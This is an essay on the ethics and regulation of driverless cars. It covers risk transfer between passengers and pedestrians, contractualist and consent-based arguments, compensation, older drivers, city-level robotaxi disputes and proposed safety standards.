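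Shariff and colleagues want policy-makers to understand these attitudes but resist the public's "more irrational biases". Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* goes further, calling human driving "a mass-casualty system we have normalized". On this view, a regulator who waits for public approval lets people die because of a misunderstanding.

But some of what looks like bias could be reasonable doubt. Suppose a company states that its car is five times as safe as a human driver, and a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true and a 20% chance that the car is really four times as dangerous. The harm the listener should expect, as a multiple of the human rate, is

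(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 4) = 0.96

This listener would expect a car advertised as five times as safe as a person to be only slightly safer, and one advertised as equally safe to cause harm at 1.6 times the human rate. In two experiments by Liu, Wang and Vincent, students knew that a self-driving car was supposed to be as safe as the average driver, but they trusted it less, which largely explained why they were less willing to accept its risk. Cruise gave people good reason for such doubts when it left the dragging out of its account of a crash. Independent crash data should reduce the margin that doubters demand, but more advertising probably would not.

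Advertising driverless cars mainly on safety could make things worse, because each crash may then feel like a betrayal. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working. The second had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People chose the first, although it was nearly twice as likely to fail them, apparently because they hate being hurt by something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues suggest talking more about the cars' convenience.

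People can debate whether the vaccine choice is a mistake, since they may reasonably care how they come to harm as well as how often. But evidence can disprove the belief that an average driver is safer than a driverless car. For Waymo's cars in the cities where they operate, the evidence is strongly against that belief, so a regulator shouldn't ban them because of it. A regulator also shouldn't simply adopt the fourfold or fivefold margin, which may partly reflect the same belief.

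Regulators have more reason to respect wishes that don't depend on a factual mistake. About three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to think so. The same share wanted to be able to take over the controls if something went wrong. Granting that wish in a driverless taxi could be dangerous, because the passenger might have given up driving after failing an eye test.

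## Who bears the risk when the average falls

Passengers can refuse to ride in a driverless taxi, but pedestrians are exposed to its risks whether or not they agree. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 700,000 travel only by car and 300,000 only on foot. Each year 70 people die in cars and 45 die on foot. A company offers to replace every human driver with software that protects passengers very well but is worse than people at noticing someone crossing the road. Deaths in cars would fall to 14 and deaths on foot would rise to 60, so the total would fall from 115 to 74. May the city accept the offer, given that it would put pedestrians at greater risk?

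*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes a similar case from Goodall, in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought this might be unacceptable, although it saves a net 900 lives. This kind of change, which lowers total harm but raises it for some group, is a risk transfer.

### The case against relying on the total

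Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but they don't think that is enough. Overall harm is hard to compare fairly because it depends on the roads and the cars. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous types of road, as large as the safety margin that Liu and colleagues' respondents wanted. Suppose a driverless fleet has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, but only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same car might do better than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". It matters to a regulator, though not to a pedestrian, because adding automatic braking to human-driven cars might save more lives.

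They also object to risk transfer itself, especially when the added risk falls on road workers, children, older people or others who are already vulnerable. Releasing immature driverless cars now to save lives later also transfers risk, from future road users to present ones.

A related worry is that the remaining risk may be concentrated. Koopman imagines a country where every car is driverless and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Human drivers in America kill about 7,500 pedestrians of all ages a year, so children would face far more risk than they do now. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a driverless car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer in that case, so the objection must be that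 the company could make its cars stop. Concentration therefore matters mainly as a sign that some group is worse off or that somebody has failed to fix a fault.

Finally, they want computer drivers to meet the same standard of care as people. In court, a long record of careful driving doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone, and a person who saves a thousand lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". This is a good reason to make a company answer for each negligent crash, but a weaker reason to keep its cars off the road. A hospital may likewise owe damages for a botched operation and still be the best place for surgery.

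Much of this case is a plausible forecast of what the public will accept, but that doesn't show the public would be right to reject a change that would save 41 lives.

### What a refusal costs

If the invented city refuses driverless cars, 15 fewer pedestrians will die each year, but 56 more people will die in cars. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a version of this reply as perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of driverless cars, because anything that delays the cars harms the people who die in the meantime.

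Some of those people are easy to picture. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* mentions a friend of the writer who was killed by a drunk driver. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin describes a teenager thrown 30 feet through a windshield in a crash. But nobody can name the people a new technology would save. If the city accepts, 60 families will know that a machine killed a relative, while the 56 people it saved will never find out. The 60 deaths don't matter more because they are more visible.

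A licensing authority already permits the human driving that kills people in cars. This weakens the argument that the city would cause the extra deaths among pedestrians but only fail to prevent those among people in cars.

The reply is hard to resist if the city has only two options. Usually it has more, because engineers can change the software.

### Three rules for the same city

Suppose the company could also supply balanced software, or pedestrian-first software that makes the car brake hard whenever anyone comes near the kerb, so that other cars often hit it from behind.

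| Who or what drives | Deaths in cars | Deaths on foot | Total | Risk in cars, per 100,000 people | Risk on foot, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 70 | 45 | 115 | 10 | 15 |
| Passenger-first software | 14 | 60 | 74 | 2 | 20 |
| Balanced software | 42 | 39 | 81 | 6 | 13 |
| Pedestrian-first software | 84 | 24 | 108 | 12 | 8 |

A regulator who minimises total harm would choose the passenger-first software. One who allows no group to become worse off would choose the balanced software, because it is the only version under which both groups gain. One who gives absolute priority to the worst-off group would choose the pedestrian-first software, because its highest risk to either group is 12 per 100,000, compared with 13 for the balanced version.

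Minimising the total treats every death alike, but it lets a large group's gains outweigh a small group's losses. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) calls this "collectivist" weighing and notes that it is standard in risk analysis. Medical ethics applies a stricter test to clinical trials, in which the benefits to each individual must outweigh the risks to that individual. The passenger-first software would fail that test, because people who only walk get no benefit from it.

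An expert group that advised the European Commission adopted a version of the no-group-worse-off rule in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Under this version, no category of road user should face more harm than it would from conventional driving, and gains such as cleaner air can't offset added harm. In the invented city, seven more people die each year under this rule than if total deaths were minimised, which seems reasonable to accept to avoid sacrificing pedestrians.

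But a strict version of the rule would also reject software that saved 56 people in cars and killed one more pedestrian. The result also depends on how finely the regulator divides people into groups. If a regulator checked 40 groups with a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, about two groups would appear worse off even if none were. Applied to individuals, the rule would forbid nearly everything. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that principles that truly forbid adding up harms would rule out all action if they covered ordinary risky conduct. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that a right against every imposed risk would require drastic limits on freedom, but holds that such risks still need to be justified. Koopman's own version forbids only a "substantive" increase in risk for an identifiable group, which avoids the absurd cases,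 but someone must still decide what counts as substantive.

Giving absolute priority to the people at highest risk can lead to many more deaths overall. The pedestrian-first software lowers the highest risk by 1 in 100,000, but it kills 27 more people a year than the balanced software. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes that software should reduce the largest expected harm only while everyone else's expected harm stays below a danger threshold. A threshold of 11 per 100,000 for people in cars would rule out the pedestrian-first software. Most of the people killed in the invented city were travelling by car, although each pedestrian faced a higher risk. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) discusses this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

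### Comparing complaints one person at a time

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, offers a middle course between these rules. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that people may object to a principle only because of the burden they themselves would bear, and that the person with the heaviest burden has the strongest objection. In the "ex ante" version, a burden is the harm multiplied by its probability before anything has happened.

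A pedestrian's yearly risk is 7 in 100,000 higher under the passenger-first software than under the balanced version. The balanced version raises the risk for someone in a car by only 4 in 100,000, so the pedestrian has the stronger complaint. People in cars have a complaint of 6 against the pedestrian-first software, while pedestrians have a complaint of 5 against the balanced version, so the balanced version is the better choice in both comparisons. If the passenger-first software were the only alternative to human drivers, though, the pedestrian's complaint against it would be 5 and the car user's complaint against keeping human drivers would be 8, so the city should accept the transfer of risk to pedestrians.

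It seems right that pedestrians can demand better software where it is available, but can't forever veto a much larger gain for others. The conflict would disappear if everyone in the city drove and walked in the same proportions. Each person's yearly risk of death would then fall from 11.5 to 7.4 in 100,000 under the passenger-first software, even though more people would die on foot. Shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians is therefore a problem of justice mainly when they are different people.

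"Ex post" contractualists object that somebody will certainly die, and that this person's complaint should count in full however unlikely their death was beforehand. Rüger defends this view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, arguing that the ex ante alternative has implications most contractualists could not accept. But the ex post view gives the city little guidance, because somebody dies under every option.

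### Rules inside the software

A car also distributes risk each time it chooses a path. Moving left to give a cyclist more room brings its passenger closer to oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned several ethical rules into a formula for scoring possible paths. Each road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out an adjustment for who is responsible for the danger, the score is roughly

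cost = (a × average risk) + (b × average difference in risk) + (c × greatest possible harm)

The car takes the path with the lowest score. The weights a, b and c set how much total harm, equality and the worst-off person count in that score. The car rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path remains.

The equality term can make the car choose a path that is worse for one person and no better for the other. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, in some small unit, while another gives both of them 5. With equal weights and the same greatest harm, the first path scores 3 + 4 = 7 and the second scores 5 + 0 = 5, so the car would choose the second.

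Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner, with equal weights, with a selfish one that protected only the car's own occupants, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The ethical planner reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it raised the highest risks to the car. But the harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated crashes was about the same with both planners, which the researchers attributed to errors in their risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence about real streets.

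*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) adds that the same manoeuvre may carry a different risk from each road user's perspective. A car may pass a cyclist at a distance its software classifies as safe, but the cyclist can't know what the car will do next and may swerve.

### Have driverless cars shifted risk onto pedestrians?

Waymo's results to June 2026 show no sign of it. The last column of the table accounts for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the expected numbers.

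| Injury crashes with | Expected at human rate | Observed | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

At human crash rates, these three groups would have been in about 20% of injury crashes, but they were in only 13% of Waymo's, so they benefited slightly more than people in cars. Teoh and colleagues' count showed no improvement for cyclists, which is a reason for some caution, but it was based on three crashes.

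The table doesn't divide pedestrians by age or disability, so risk could have shifted to a smaller group without the table showing it. Suppose people over 80 would have been in 5% of the expected pedestrian crashes, or between four and five. If all seven injured pedestrians had been over 80, that group's risk would have risen by half while the total fell by 93%. This is unlikely, but Waymo could easily rule it out by publishing the victims' ages where it knows them. The table doesn't separate out road workers, emergency crews or wheelchair users either.

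The European group would apply its rule to each new model or software update, whereas Waymo's figures combine all its releases. There were only 24 such crashes in 271 million miles, too few to check a single release against the rule. The figures also come from city streets with hardly any snow, so they provide little evidence of the risk to a pedestrian on an unlit country road.

Crash counts leave out some harms. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, so a cyclist who swerved to avoid a Waymo car and fell would not be counted. A crash that injures four people counts the same as one that injures one person. A car that blocks an ambulance may harm the patient without being in a crash, and one that drives past a stopped school bus frightens parents even if it hits nobody.

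### Older people as victims, drivers and passengers

An old person may walk to the shops, drive to the doctor and take a taxi home, and the rules apply differently each time.

Older pedestrians are fragile, but Geisslinger and colleagues followed official ethics advice and left age out of their harm estimates, so their software would underestimate the harm to an 85-year-old. The omission has a good reason, since few people want age to determine whom a car hits. But a car can slow down for someone who is crossing slowly without making that choice. The European group recommends extra caution around people with reduced mobility, as long as it doesn't raise the harm to other road users above its present level.

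Under all three rules, the oldest drivers are among the first that a driverless fleet should replace, because they crash often per mile and are more likely to die when they do. People outside the car would also benefit. Counting years of life instead of lives would weaken this case, because an 85-year-old has fewer years left to lose.

After Denmark introduced a memory test for older drivers, more older people died while walking or cycling. The test seems to have shifted risk onto people who were already fragile. A regulator who wants no group to become worse off should offer older drivers safe transport before taking away their licences.

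Older people gain mobility as passengers, but none of the three rules counts that gain. Suppose a housebound woman starts taking driverless taxis for 2,000 miles a year. At Waymo's rate of one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, her trips would have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian each year. A strict ban on raising anyone's risk would count that chance against her trips and give no weight to the friends she could visit. A reader commenting on Koopman's article made the broader point that extra travel has to be weighed against extra risk, and that this is partly a judgement about what makes life worth living.

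The pedestrians exposed to the small risk she poses also have less reason to complain than it may seem, since most of them will grow old and may need to make such trips themselves. This helps explain why society lets old people drive. The same reasoning applies to the company's passengers, who are pedestrians at other times, but not to the company itself, which is never exposed to the risk in that way.

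### Who gets the benefit first

Koopman imagines robotaxis that eliminate the risk to their affluent passengers but triple the risk to poorer pedestrians. American road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600, but everyone killed would be a pedestrian. In Waymo's record so far, by contrast, people who never ride in its cars are also less likely to be hurt by them than by human drivers, so poor pedestrians in San Francisco get some of the benefit without paying a fare.

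People outside the service area get almost none of the benefit. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Saving Lives, Doctor Calls It 'A Public Health Breakthrough'*, the equipment on a Waymo costs $100,000 on top of the car, so few people could buy one. A taxi company can spread that cost over many passengers in a dense city, but a village has too few. Older people in rural areas, who lose the most when they stop driving, are therefore likely to wait longest for driverless cars.

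This is unequal, but no risk is transferred, because a taxi in Phoenix doesn't make a village more dangerous. Keeping taxis out of Phoenix until villages have them would help nobody. The inequality is a better argument for subsidising rural services, or for making a company serve some less profitable places in return for its permit. The European group lists equal access to mobility among its principles of justice. City residents also face the faults of early software, so testing where the service will open is at least fairer than testing in a neighbourhood that may never get it.

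### Paying people for the extra risk

Endörfer considers whether a company could make a risk transfer fair by paying those who lose out. In the example, Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, and he loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of this injury, so about ten of them will be injured. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Both payments have the same expected value, but it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. Endörfer concludes that people like Jeb are owed payment for the actual injury, and that ex ante contractualism can't explain why.

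This is a serious problem for the method that gave a sensible answer in the invented city. One could keep that method for choosing the software and add a separate duty to compensate whoever gets hurt. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy takes it as clear that such a duty exists in at least some cases.

Suppose the city adopted the passenger-first software and valued each death at $5 million. Paying every pedestrian in advance for the added risk would give each of them $250 a year, and the family of a pedestrian who was killed would receive nothing more. If the company paid after each death instead, it would have to pay for all 60 deaths, because nobody could tell which 15 people would have survived under human drivers. That would cost each car user about $430 a year. The city could afford it, but full compensation leaves a person no worse off, and no payment can do that for someone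 who has died. Payment can therefore justify a risk of injury better than a risk of death.

Compensation also can't replace precautions. Endörfer compares payment schemes only after assuming that the airlines have done everything they can to prevent accidents. In the invented city, the company could still install the balanced software, so it shouldn't be able to pay compensation instead.

Unequal compensation can even encourage companies to put risk on the poor. Koopman and Widen report an argument that people injured in disadvantaged areas probably receive less from defendants than people injured elsewhere, which would make those areas cheaper places to test unproven cars. Paying the same amount for the same injury everywhere would remove that incentive.

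## Whether people consent to the risk

Compensation is easier to defend when people agreed to the risk. Someone who orders a driverless taxi has agreed, at least roughly, unlike the pedestrian who crosses in front of it or the driver in the next lane.

Even passengers don't know much about what they are agreeing to. Most of the safety figures come from the company, and a software update may change the risk between one ride and the next. A tourist who wants to try a Waymo has more choice than an 87-year-old who has no other way to reach the doctor. Still, passengers can refuse, and they get a ride in return for the risk. An owner who relies on supervised automation also accepts a risk, but can't accept it for the people the car may hit.

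### The road as a drug trial

An author quoted on Schneier on Security compared automated-vehicle testing with a drug trial, but admitted that the two are not strictly parallel. Drug trials allow for deaths too, so the comparison fails as a complaint about the number of deaths. It is more persuasive about consent, because a patient hears the risks, signs a form and can leave the trial later, while nobody asks people waiting at a crossing for their consent.

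Medicine doesn't always require individual consent, though. American rules let doctors test an emergency treatment on unconscious patients if those patients stand to benefit directly and the researchers have consulted the local community and publicised the trial beforehand. A city could consult its residents about driverless cars in much the same way.

Pedestrians would also have to be likely to benefit. By Waymo's figures they are, since its cars could drive about 13 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced without putting pedestrians in more danger. Nobody had evidence like this when Uber was testing in Tempe, so the objection was much stronger then. It is still strong when a company publishes no mileage, or when Waymo begins driving in snow.

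### Nobody agreed to human drivers either

Nobody asks the residents of Phoenix whether a 17-year-old may start driving there or an 88-year-old may keep driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that requiring actual consent would let any resident veto anyone else's driving in the town. Even if each of a million residents were 99.999% likely to agree to a new driver, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 22,000. A pedestrian's lack of consent therefore can't be enough to rule out driverless cars, because it would also rule out every other car.

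This reply shows only that people may impose some risks without asking. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. Any fixed limit looks arbitrary, because even a harm as small as stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. Tired and drunk drivers are also a poor precedent for machines. Drunk driving is illegal, and it persists more because enforcement is weak than because people accept it.

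In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that injured people should receive compensation when the person who hurt them had imposed a greater or different risk than they imposed in return. Two careful drivers on the same road put each other in about the same danger, so neither owes the other for an ordinary accident. A pilot whose plane falls on a house owes the owner compensation because the owner never put the pilot in comparable danger. Fletcher was writing about compensation, not about which activities to ban, but the same idea helps explain why people tolerate each other's driving.

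Older drivers do rather well by this test. Per mile, 85-year-old drivers are involved in 22% more deaths of people outside their cars than middle-aged drivers are. But an 85-year-old who drives 2,000 miles a year imposes about a quarter of the yearly risk on those people that a middle-aged person driving 10,000 miles does. Older drivers are also more fragile, which puts them in more danger from other people's cars. Drivers under 30 have a weaker case, since they endanger people outside their cars more per mile than older drivers do.

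But children, blind people and most people who can't afford a car don't drive, so they face danger from other people's driving without imposing a similar one. Sven Ove Hansson's account in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) covers them better. It starts from a right not to face risks that other people create. Other considerations can override that right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who faces it. In the simplest case, one person may endanger another by driving because the other may do the same. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risk and benefit, so someone who never drives may gain enough from ambulances and food deliveries to make their exposure fair.

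Driverless taxis could make this exchange fairer by giving people who can't drive more of the benefit. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (Sparrow and Howard, 2017) cites an estimate that driverless vehicles could increase the miles Americans travel by up to 14% by letting older people, disabled people and people without licences make more trips. If the cars were at least about 12% safer per mile than human drivers, the extra travel would not increase total harm.

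### Is a company's fleet part of the exchange?

Unlike a fellow driver, a taxi company is never in physical danger on the road. Neither is a bus company or a haulage firm, and few people think buses have no right to use the road. The company's passengers still share in the exchange of risk between road users.

Another difference is that one system does all the driving. Sparrow and Howard note that cars with the same software effectively have the same driver, and argue that the software's engineers are responsible for all their accidents. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would drive about 200 million miles a year and have about five crashes that injure pedestrians. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year on the same streets would have one such crash about every 290 years. If Waymo counts as a single driver, it imposes far more risk on others than anyone imposes on it. But it would take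 20,000 such people to drive as many miles, and they would have about 69 of these crashes a year.

One company's fleet imposes more risk than one person does, which on Fletcher's view is a good reason to make the company pay for injuries its cars cause, even when nobody was negligent. It is not a good reason to ban the fleet, because pedestrians' safety depends on the total risk they face. Hansson's condition is more demanding, since people who never ride must also gain from the system. Lower risk on the street is such a gain, and Waymo seems to provide it where its cars now drive. A company that made its passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk would need to offer pedestrians some other benefit.

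### What people would agree to

Contract theories replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, what people would agree to under suitable conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it, or even how likely each position was. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they would know how many people held each position and would choose the rules with the best average outcome.

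The two assumptions lead to different choices in the invented city of car users and pedestrians. If a position means a level of risk, Harsanyi's residents would choose the passenger-first software, which has the lowest average risk, and Rawls's would choose the pedestrian-first software, which has the lowest risk for the worse-off group. Contractualists like Scanlon instead ask which person has the strongest complaint, and that comparison favoured the balanced software.

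The encyclopedia's entry expresses doubt that such thought experiments help with real-life risks, and the different answers they produce support that doubt. The answers agree more readily when a change makes everyone safer and everyone knows it. But hypothetical consent is only an argument that a policy is fair. No resident has actually consented, and a company that relies on hypothetical consent is deciding for itself what the residents would have said.

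### Who may admit or exclude the cars

A legislature or a local vote can authorise a risk on behalf of everyone, including people who object. This is weaker than individual consent, but voters can see who made the decision and can later vote them out. Several American cities are now arguing over who should make that decision.

The Minneapolis ordinance would have required a human monitor with a driver's licence in every driverless taxi from October 2027. Its supporters argued largely that the taxis would put ride-hailing drivers out of work, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey, whose spokesperson called the ordinance a "back door ban", wanted the state to regulate instead. But state legislators had failed to agree on a law that spring, and it was unclear whether the city had the authority to act. Frey vetoed the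 ordinance, and in October seven council members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

It is hard to say what Minneapolis has consented to. Seven members are a majority of the 13-member council, but the mayor was elected too. The vote is also poor evidence of how members judged the risk, since a member could think the cars safe and still want to protect drivers' jobs. Monitors might not have made the cars safer either. A car at 25 miles an hour travels 22 metres in two seconds, and Sparrow and Howard report that a person needs at least that long, and sometimes more than 30 seconds, to regain awareness of the road before taking control.

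San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to urge California to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the demand for more local control in November, after a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). In San Francisco, Supervisor Jackie Fielder asked for residents to have a vote after Waymo cars killed a well-known neighbourhood cat and hit a dog (eWeek, *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, 2025).

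When a city decides whether to allow driverless cars, most of the voters are people who will meet the cars on the street. But a city cannot vote on whether an 85-year-old from the next town may drive in, because a state licence is enough. This difference is defensible, since a single permit may admit thousands of driverless cars, which makes a vote practical.

A local ban on driverless taxis also imposes a risk without consent. Residents who would be safer with the taxis still face the risk from human drivers, and people who can't drive lose a way to travel, even though many of them may have voted against the ban. A ban can still be legitimate, but its supporters can't claim that everyone has agreed to it.

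### When safer machines make human driving wrong

If people may impose only the risks that a fair exchange requires, human driving becomes harder to justify once machines drive more safely. Sparrow and Howard argue that selling driverless vehicles is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. Once the vehicles put other people at less risk than human drivers do, they argue, driving oneself should be illegal, because the human driver becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They think people have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to endanger others. They take public support for drink-driving laws as a sign that people resent risks that travel doesn't require.

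Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law toward a ban on human driving. A pedestrian might sue a driver who took the wheel of a car that could have driven itself more safely, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. Because people keep their cars for years, Sparrow and Howard expect the ban to be gradual, perhaps requiring new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls.

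The comparison with drunkenness works only for drivers who are more dangerous than the machine, and a machine that is safer than the average driver may still be more dangerous than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard treat this mainly as a problem for introducing the machines. They expect engineers to solve it quickly, and think governments should aim for the fewest deaths overall anyway. The problem is worse for a ban on human driving, because forcing a very safe driver to use such a machine would put pedestrians in more danger. There may be few drivers safer than the machine on the streets where Waymo now operates, since its cars seem to crash less than even sober, attentive drivers.

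Sparrow and Howard also consider why the public has never demanded speed limiters, which would save many lives. They answer that limiters seem to take something away from drivers, while automated driving seems to add something. That may be true for a commuter who wants to read, but many older people would see compulsory automation as a loss. Sparrow and Howard's answer is also only a prediction about attitudes, and anyone who thinks human driving is wrong because it creates unnecessary risk should want speed limiters now.

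Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, say that Sparrow and Howard assert the comparison without arguing for it, and they offer their own argument. Their principle is that if two ways of reaching the same end are equally available, work about equally well and cost about the same, but one puts other people at significantly higher risk, a person must choose the safer way, even if it costs modestly more. They think this best explains why drunk driving is wrong, since a drunk person can usually wait or find a sober driver. The principle would also make ordinary driving wrong once automated cars were as available and useful as other cars, comparable in cost and less dangerous to others.

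They think wanting to enjoy driving is no excuse, because people can do that on a racetrack. They accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already.

Much depends on what counts as a significant risk and a modest cost. Bhargava and Berkey suggest that even a 5% or 10% higher risk is significant when it falls on a large population. A rough test is

yearly benefit to others = miles driven × deaths per mile × share prevented × value of a life

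Drivers aged 30 to 69 are involved in about 0.44 deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists per 100 million miles. If a life is valued at $5 million, a machine that prevented a tenth of these deaths would provide an annual benefit of about $22 for each person who drives 10,000 miles a year, and one that prevented all of them would provide $220. Including injuries and deaths in other cars could raise these sums several times over, but a 10% improvement would still justify only a small sacrifice. The number of lives saved is far more impressive across the whole country, but the costs grow in proportion.

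Bhargava and Berkey's principle applies to few people today, because it concerns cars that can drive anywhere without human attention, and nobody can buy one. Even after such cars go on sale, they oppose an immediate ban, because many people could not afford to switch. They suggest tax credits, taxes on ordinary cars and a buyback scheme to speed up the change.

Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, a legal column from 2016, gives more weight to people's freedom to take risks. American law lets people go skydiving and doesn't make everyone buy the safest car. People who fear flying may drive instead, although driving is more dangerous, because forcing them onto a plane would harm them. Someone terrified of driverless cars could ask for the same consideration. But the column ultimately favours an eventual ban on human driving, because human drivers endanger other people and standards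 rise as equipment improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, for example, but nobody would now defend selling a car without them.

Liberty is a stronger argument for letting the oldest people drive than this suggests, since most of the people who die in their crashes are the drivers themselves or their passengers. A ban on human driving would also make everyone's movements depend on companies and governments. One of Schneier's readers warned that self-driving cars would be easy to control centrally, and the stalled Waymos in San Francisco showed how a power cut could strand a city with no human drivers.

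### Two older drivers

Suppose Ruth, who is 86 and lives in Phoenix, drives 2,000 miles a year. Her car costs $4,000 a year to keep, and driverless taxis would cost $2.50 a mile, or $5,000 a year. Using the rate for drivers over 70, the calculation above values the risk she poses to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists at about $60 a year. Even if the full harm to others were several times as large, it would hardly oblige her to spend an extra $1,000 a year. Her own fragility may be a better reason to switch, but she should decide for herself whether to accept that risk.

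If the fare fell to $2 a mile, switching to taxis would cost her nothing, and Bhargava and Berkey's argument would apply if the taxis served her as well as her car. A neighbour who drove 10,000 miles a year would still pay $20,000 in fares. A duty to stop driving might therefore apply to the oldest drivers first, because they drive so little that taxis can cost about as much as owning a car.

The taxis also reduce the harm of wrongly taking away someone's licence. Most people who fail a screening test may be safe drivers. If Ruth is one of them, losing her licence costs her $1,000 a year and takes away some of her independence, so the authority can reasonably use a fairly crude test. Walter, also 86, lives 40 miles from town with no bus or taxi. The same mistake could cut him off from his doctor and friends, or lead him to cycle beside a fast road. Before taking his licence, the authority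 should have much better evidence, such as a road test, and should consider restricting him to familiar roads.

Bhargava and Berkey's principle doesn't require Walter to stop driving, because it requires people to switch only when the safer option works about as well. If his sight or judgement has failed badly, the reason to stop him is that he imposes far more danger on others than other drivers impose on him. That reason would hold even if he had no other way to travel. But without a licence he would still face danger from everyone else's cars while benefiting much less from the system. Hansson's account can require society to make up for inequalities that disease and disability cause, so an authority that takes Walter's licence should also make sure he can get to town.

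## Standards that regulators and campaigners have proposed

An authority can't test Walter's driving until somebody has written down what counts as good enough. Governments and campaigners are now writing such standards for machines. The standards differ in which human driver a machine is compared with and in what a company has to prove.

### Less harm than human driving

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry proposed the rule now called positive risk balance. As Koopman and Widen quote it, licensing an automated system is justified only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission accepted some technically unavoidable risk, provided the balance stayed positive.

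The quoted rule doesn't specify which human driving counts. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, take the benchmark to be a state-of-the-art car with a human at the wheel, which is a harder test than the average car on the road. An automation feature could pass against the average car but fail against the same car driven by hand. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early users of one such feature had about 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment, yet still did much better than American vehicles in general.

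Engineers have a similar rule called GAMAB, from the French for "at least as good overall", under which a new system has to match the systems already in use. In Phoenix, that meant human drivers ten years ago but could mean Waymo today, so the rule gets stricter whenever a better system comes into use. Both rules measure total harm, so either would have allowed the invented city to shift risk onto its pedestrians.

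### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a stricter standard. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would have been without those vehicles. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

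Goodall's model driver, a rough stand-in for the careful and competent driver, has a third fewer crashes than the average driver. A driverless fleet that met this standard would still make the roads more dangerous if it increased driving by more than half, or if it mostly replaced people who drive more safely than the model driver.

The British government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It chose a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers rather than "higher than" it, because nobody had defined the higher standard and an additional British requirement might delay the cars. It also rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, some police forces' crash records are unreliable, and crash figures arrive only after a minister has had to decide.

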